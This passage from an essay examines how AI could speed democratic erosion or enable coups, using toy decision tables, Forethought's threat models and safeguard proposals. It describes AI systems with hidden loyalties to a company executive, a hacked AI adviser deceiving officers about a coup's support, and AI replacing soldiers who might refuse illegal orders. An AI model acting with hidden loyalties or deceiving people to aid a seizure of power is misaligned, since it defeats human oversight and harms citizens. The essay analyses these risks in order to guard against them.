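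| Method | Clerical work | Waiting | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor decrees | 20 months | 28 months | 48 months | None |
| AI only | 2 months | 28 months | 30 months | 38% |
| Decrees only | 20 months | 10 months | 30 months | 38% |
| AI and decrees | 2 months | 10 months | 12 months | 75% |

In this example, ruling by decree saves a leader as much time as using AI does. Adding AI cuts the timetable by 38% under ordinary lawmaking but by 60% under rule by decree, where clerical work takes up two-thirds of the time. AI therefore helps a leader most where the slower checks have already failed.

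The table probably overstates AI's effect, because staff can do much of the clerical work while the leader waits. If they could do all 20 months of that work during the 28 months of waiting, AI would save no time.

Leaders have shortened the wait for court seats to open without AI, for example by lowering the retirement age for judges in Hungary and dismissing the constitutional judges in El Salvador. The rapid American decline in 2025 came largely from decrees, which depended more on Trump's signature than on AI.

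A government can also ignore court rulings. In early 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had violated in 74 cases, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts* (2026).

### How AI can help courts, journalists and oppositions

The same technology can help opponents notice what a government is doing. An opposition party with few staff can now use AI to compare a long bill with existing law overnight and find harmful clauses hidden in it. In 2016, volunteers in Brazil launched Rosie, a program that flags suspicious expense claims by members of Congress.

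AI can also make it safer to report what opponents find. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, journalists used AI-generated presenters to read the news so that the authorities could not identify and arrest the reporters.

AI may also help courts work faster. The judge in the deportation case took about ten weeks after the trial to issue a 161-page ruling, and AI could speed up the research and drafting behind such a ruling. It could do little to shorten the time each side needs to gather evidence and respond to the other's arguments.

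If AI speeds up the government but not the courts, more unlawful measures will be in force at any one time. Suppose a government issues two unlawful measures a month and courts take ten months to strike each one down. About 20 are then in force at any time. If AI lets the government issue 20 a month and the courts still take ten months over each, that rises to about 200. In practice, the extra cases would probably slow the courts down further.

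Judges can limit this damage by suspending a measure while they consider the case. Anthropic sued in California on 9 March 2026, and by 27 March a judge had blocked the government from enforcing that designation during the lawsuit (Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to do the same for the other designation, so how quickly this protection comes depends heavily on the judges.

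Finding an abuse doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Citizens have to believe the warning and expect others to respond, and a government can use AI to produce false accusations until people stop trusting any accusation. Governments also usually have better access to private data than their opponents, who depend mainly on public records and leaks.

Forethought recommends giving legislatures their own technical experts and ensuring that several independent groups have access to the most capable AI. Both measures would help opponents keep up, but a legislature that already serves the leader has little reason to use the experts.

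## Would an AI-assisted takeover still need a decisive rupture?

Every successful seizure described so far needed people to carry it out. Troops kept Peru's legislators out of Congress for Alberto Fujimori in 1992, but Pedro Castillo's own police escort arrested him thirty years later. Gradual aggrandizement also needs judges to uphold the new laws and officials to apply them. If AI could do that work, past cases would be a poorer guide to whether a takeover has to include a rupture.

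### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a detailed case for Forethought, a research organisation, that a small group could seize power in an AI-enabled coup by using advanced AI for work that once needed many willing people. They had in mind AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking, and that can also control robots. AI was far from that level then, but many researchers and company leaders thought it could plausibly get there within five or ten years.

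Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could weaken that check.

A leader could replace people with AI systems loyal to one person. A president might argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, and a war scare could lead the armed forces to deploy it before anyone had decided how it should handle illegal orders. The army would not have to automate completely, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

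The earlier example of 100 officials shows why replacing only some officials can be enough. Sixty of them oppose an illegal order, which fails if 40 refuse. If the president replaces 35 officials at random with obedient AI, about 39 opponents remain, too few to stop the order even if they all refuse. If monitoring can identify the opponents, the president needs to replace only 21 of them.

An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an army or ministry while secretly working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Forethought judged that the deception researchers had produced in AI by 2025 was basic and easy to detect. Such deception might become much harder to detect if a company's own AI did most of the work of building new systems, with few people watching.

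Only a few people might have access to the most capable AI. Rising costs could reduce the number of developers, a government could merge them into one project, and companies could withhold dangerous abilities from the public. A president or chief executive might then have far better strategic advice and hacking tools than anyone trying to stop them.

### Where elected leaders fit

Forethought separates coups that use military AI from conventional coups and backsliding. Elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power belong mainly in the conventional group, because they can do much of this without robot soldiers. AI could help them win large majorities, enforce old laws selectively against opponents and replace officials who might refuse orders. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) gives this route as much prominence as military coups and privately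 built armies.

The two groups also overlap. A leader who has already weakened the legislature and courts would face less resistance to putting military AI under their personal command.

In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, a head of state takes control of AI development and uses it to win landslide elections. He secretly stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. When he eventually dissolves the legislature, nobody can meaningfully oppose him. This is a rupture, but he already has so much control that it is unclear why he needs one.

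*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a pseudonymous essay (nonplus, 2026), also treats heads of government as the main danger. It estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. The numbers are largely gut estimates, so the ranking of routes is more useful than the percentages.

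### Would the rupture come earlier?

If AI makes a seizure of power more likely to succeed, a leader may attempt one before removing as many checks. If obedient machines had been stationed near South Korea's National Assembly in 2024, they might have closed it before legislators could vote to end martial law. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term "snap coups" for the extreme case, in which whoever controls a superintelligent system can override any political or military authority.

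In the invented decision rule from earlier, a leader attempts to seize power if the value of trying, 20*p* − 10, exceeds *c*, the value of carrying on without a seizure, where *p* is the chance of success. Suppose AI adds 0.25 to *p* at every stage, up to a maximum of 1.

| Checks removed | *p* without AI | Value of striking | *p* with AI | Value of striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −4 | 0.55 | 1 |
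| 1 | 0.40 | −2 | 0.65 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.85 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 5 | 1.00 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 7 | 1.00 | 10 |

If *c* is 4, the leader now strikes after removing the second check instead of the fourth. But if AI raises *c* from 4 to 9 and leaves *p* unchanged, the leader never strikes, because a seizure is worth 7 at most.

Software that identifies disloyal officials may well both make a seizure safer and make everyday orders easier to enforce, which leaves the leader with less to gain from a seizure. With both changes, the leader still strikes after removing the fourth check, as without AI. But if something can always go wrong and *p* never exceeds 0.95, striking is worth at most 9, and the leader never strikes. Whether there is a rupture at all therefore depends on a small difference in the odds.

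The order in which governments adopt different kinds of AI could matter more than the total effect. Tools for surveillance, prosecution and campaigning mainly raise *c*, while weapons that need no soldiers mainly raise *p*. Governments already use AI for surveillance and paperwork, but soldiers still operate most weapons. Ruptures may therefore become rarer at first, and the risk of a sudden one may grow later in countries that automate their armed forces.

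AI could also make success more valuable. Forethought argues that AI might keep coup leaders in power indefinitely. If full power is worth 20 instead of 10, striking is worth 30*p* − 10, and a leader whose *c* is 4 strikes after the second check even at the original odds. A leader whose advantage in AI is temporary has another reason to hurry, because opponents could catch up.

### Would it become unnecessary?

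Most of the 17 breakdowns examined earlier did not clearly involve a rupture, and AI could make the gradual route more attractive. It might also ease an old problem for autocrats, who often appoint loyal but incompetent people because capable ones can turn on them. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an argument made with the security expert Bruce Schneier that rulers can use AI to monitor subordinates more closely or to replace them.

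Some governments are already interested in handing their operations to AI. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. This is evidence that such plans exist, but because the country is an autocracy, it isn't evidence that an elected leader has used one to end a democracy.

Monitoring civil servants with AI could weaken democratic checks sooner than replacing them would. Maria Nagawa, in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), argues that civil servants can resist abuses partly because politicians cannot see everything they think or do. AI can combine personnel records that governments once kept in separate systems, which helps leaders find and punish people they consider disloyal. A ministry might then stop refusing improper orders without a round of firings large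 enough to make the news.

Citizens could lose leverage in a similar way. Forethought compares AI revenue to oil revenue, which often makes governments less accountable because they depend less on taxing ordinary people. If a few AI companies funded the state, a leader would have less reason to keep citizens prosperous and less to fear from a strike.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone seizing it. Economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because they need human workers, audiences and officials. As organisations replace people with AI to stay competitive, votes, purchases and refusals to work could lose much of their influence. This could happen without any sudden advance in AI or any hostile act.

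Gradual disempowerment is a different danger from aggrandizement, which makes a particular leader stronger. Even the president could end up approving decisions that AI has in effect already made. Elections might continue, and the governing party might even lose them, so the country could still meet the usual minimum standard for democracy even though the winners would control less.

The account depends on a long chain of changes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this gradual scenario and one other, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. They also need to explain why voters and legislatures would not intervene while they still could. The coordination problem partly explains this, because each step might look like an ordinary efficiency measure. But governments have sometimes reversed unpopular automation.

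Other accounts of gradual AI catastrophe still include a decisive moment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. That event need not be a seizure of power, but the sequence resembles democratic erosion followed by a rupture.

### Would force and recognition still depend on people?

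Even with better surveillance, a leader whose soldiers and officials can still refuse orders may not avoid a rupture indefinitely. Such a leader might govern comfortably for years, but after losing an election could stay in power only by openly breaking the rules. People would then have to decide whether to obey, as they did in Venezuela in 2024.

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI can help a government identify its opponents, but police or soldiers still have to act on the information, and they can shirk or defect.

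AI also makes mistakes when it predicts who will be disloyal. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a trade-off between punishing harmless people and missing real threats. Suppose 100 of an army's 10,000 officers would refuse an illegal order, and a system flags 90 of them along with 5% of the others. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged officers would refuse. Dismissing them all would remove 495 officers who would have obeyed, and might turn their colleagues against the leader. A stricter threshold would flag fewer obedient officers but miss more of the 100 who would refuse.

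Even a perfect record of officers' opinions would not be enough to predict whether they will keep obeying, because an officer who has obeyed for years may stop when other units do.

Gunitsky argues that automation also gives new people the power to refuse, because rulers who replace police and censors with AI depend on the engineers who maintain it. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who installed and deposed Roman emperors. They could delay a warning or hide a threat, and the ruler might lack the technical knowledge to notice. Ordinary officials can also resist. A Chinese anti-corruption system called Zero Trust cross-referenced more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials, but local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

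A leader who relies on a few engineers is still less constrained than one who relies on an army. The leader can pay the engineers very well, and the public may never learn that they faced a choice. This constraint would weaken further if AI became able to maintain itself, as one prominent researcher told Gunitsky it soon would.

Many governments also rent their most capable AI from abroad. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched off both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A supplier's government could therefore disrupt a takeover in a country that depends on imported AI. A takeover in the United States or China would be much harder to disrupt this way, because both countries develop their own AI.

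Even a government with an obedient army needs others to accept its orders as valid. Governors, banks and foreign governments may recognise a rival authority, as the police did in Peru in 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) says that protecting American interests after a coup depends heavily on the early hours. AI could make those hours more confusing. In another Forethought scenario, plotters hack the AI adviser that most officers use so that it tells those officers the coup already has broad military support. The deception could win the officers' recognition, at least until they checked with one another.

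For now, an AI-assisted takeover in most countries would probably still depend on people. A leader can use AI to erode democracy more easily, but to stay in power after losing an election, the leader still needs soldiers and officials willing to break the law. That would change if a government put enough autonomous weapons under one person's command.

### Objections to the argument

If many people have capable AI, one group may find it harder to overpower the rest. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, argues that AI also helps activists organise and expose corruption. Forethought agrees that wide access to AI would help, especially AI that gives strategic advice. But it would not fix a flawed chain of command, because a citizen with the same chatbot as the president still cannot give orders to the president's drones. Wide access to hacking or weapons-design tools would create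 other dangers, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe.

A second objection is that developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders. An army of such systems might be harder to misuse than one of frightened conscripts. This would help most against blatant seizures like Castillo's, where the president plainly had no power to dissolve Congress in that way.

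AI that follows the law would help less once a leader had changed the law or captured the courts. During El Salvador's dispute over its constitutional judges in 2021, such a system would have had to choose between the legislature's reading of the law and the court's. In Benin in 2019, it could have enforced the rule that excluded every opposition party, because the Constitutional Court had approved it. Forethought acknowledges this difficulty and recommends testing AI on a very wide range of ambiguous cases before governments rely on it.

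Governments may also reject AI that can refuse. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a military may treat a built-in refusal as a defect, although that dispute did not concern a coup.

Slow military adoption is a stronger objection in the short term. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks to adoption, using autonomous drones as a case study. Steckler's later essay, *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), notes that the US military has more than two million troops and that people operate most of its equipment, which is generally locked up and disconnected from the internet. Even drones sold as "AI-enabled" usually need pilots and launch crews. The Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

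Armed forces have adopted other kinds of AI much faster. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's internal AI platform gained 1.7 million users in about six months. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI helped plan operations in a war on Iran in which American forces struck more than 13,000 targets. But War on the Rocks warns that without better policy, training and infrastructure, AI use could stall before it spreads beyond a few offices. And AI that helps a planner choose targets does not replace the soldiers who would have to surround a parliament.

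Steckler's essay mainly addresses AI that seizes weapons for itself. A president already lawfully commands the armed forces, so would not need to hack them. A self-coup might need only enough machines to control a few buildings in the capital. Competition could also speed up adoption. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects that every military will eventually depend entirely on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run forces. The bottlenecks are good evidence against an imminent robot coup, but weaker evidence about what a government could do after ten years of buying autonomous weapons.

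None of the past cases involved AI that could replace soldiers or officials, so the low success rate of self-coups against legislatures might not apply to a leader who no longer needs human troops. But predictions of AI-enabled coups also lack precedents, and rest on reasoning and invented scenarios. Past cases still help explain why leaders try to seize power, since fear of prosecution or defeat does not depend on the technology, though they are much weaker evidence of how often an automated seizure would succeed.

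### Which safeguards address which danger

Forethought recommends setting rules for using AI, enforcing them with technical measures and distributing power over the technology more widely. Most of its military proposals would make an early rupture less likely to succeed. Other measures limit quiet control or preserve people's ability to refuse. The table groups the main proposals by the possibility they mainly address, and includes Nagawa's call for stronger legal protection of civil servants.

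| Possibility | Safeguards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The rupture comes earlier | Divide command of autonomous weapons; ban their use against citizens; fit off-switches; buy from several suppliers; audit for hidden loyalties | A leader could demand exceptions during a crisis |
| The rupture becomes unnecessary | Ban partisan use of government AI; give legislators and opposition parties access to capable AI and usage records; limit AI monitoring of civil servants | A captured legislature or court may not enforce the rules |
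| The rupture still depends on people | Keep human officers in the chain of command; protect officials who refuse or report illegal orders | Pressure to save money or move faster could remove the people |

In the decision rule, the first group lowers *p* and the second lowers *c*. Strict limits on military AI alone would do little about a leader who can already win every election through surveillance and selective prosecution. Limits on surveillance alone might make ordinary rule less comfortable for a leader and make seizing power the better option. Governments therefore need both, with the military rules in place before autonomous weapons are common.

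Buying weapons from several suppliers also offers less protection if they all use the same company's AI to design them, because one hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every supplier. Forethought therefore wants different suppliers to use AI from independent developers.

Outsiders can check these safeguards only if they receive information about them. On 29 September 2026, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, and President Trump signed it too. Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. This arrangement falls well short of Forethought's proposal to share information with legislators from all major parties and with independent auditors.

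### Warning signs if no rupture comes

Without a rupture, no single date would tell citizens that the danger had become acute. Democracy scores might also react late, because a ministry could replace independent staff with obedient software while courts, legislatures and elections looked much the same. The arguments above suggest several changes to watch for:

- AI controlled by the executive takes over decisions at bodies meant to check it, such as the election commission or the public prosecutor's office.
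- Legislators and auditors lose access to the instructions and usage records of government AI.
- Leaks, resignations and formal objections by officials become rarer just as the government monitors its staff more closely.
- Emergency exceptions to the rules on military AI remain after the emergency ends.
- The government drops suppliers whose systems refuse unlawful orders.

Nobody has tested whether these signs predict democratic breakdown, and each can have an innocent explanation. For example, officials may object less because the government is behaving better, and a ministry may drop a supplier because its product works badly. Several signs together would be more worrying, especially if the government could no longer show that people outside the executive could stop it.

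Clear legal limits could make an AI-assisted takeover easier to recognise. If the law bans the use of autonomous weapons against citizens and requires several officials to approve any large deployment, a leader who wants to use them must break the law or repeal it in public. Either act would give judges, soldiers and protesters a shared signal to respond to, which gradual erosion usually does not provide.
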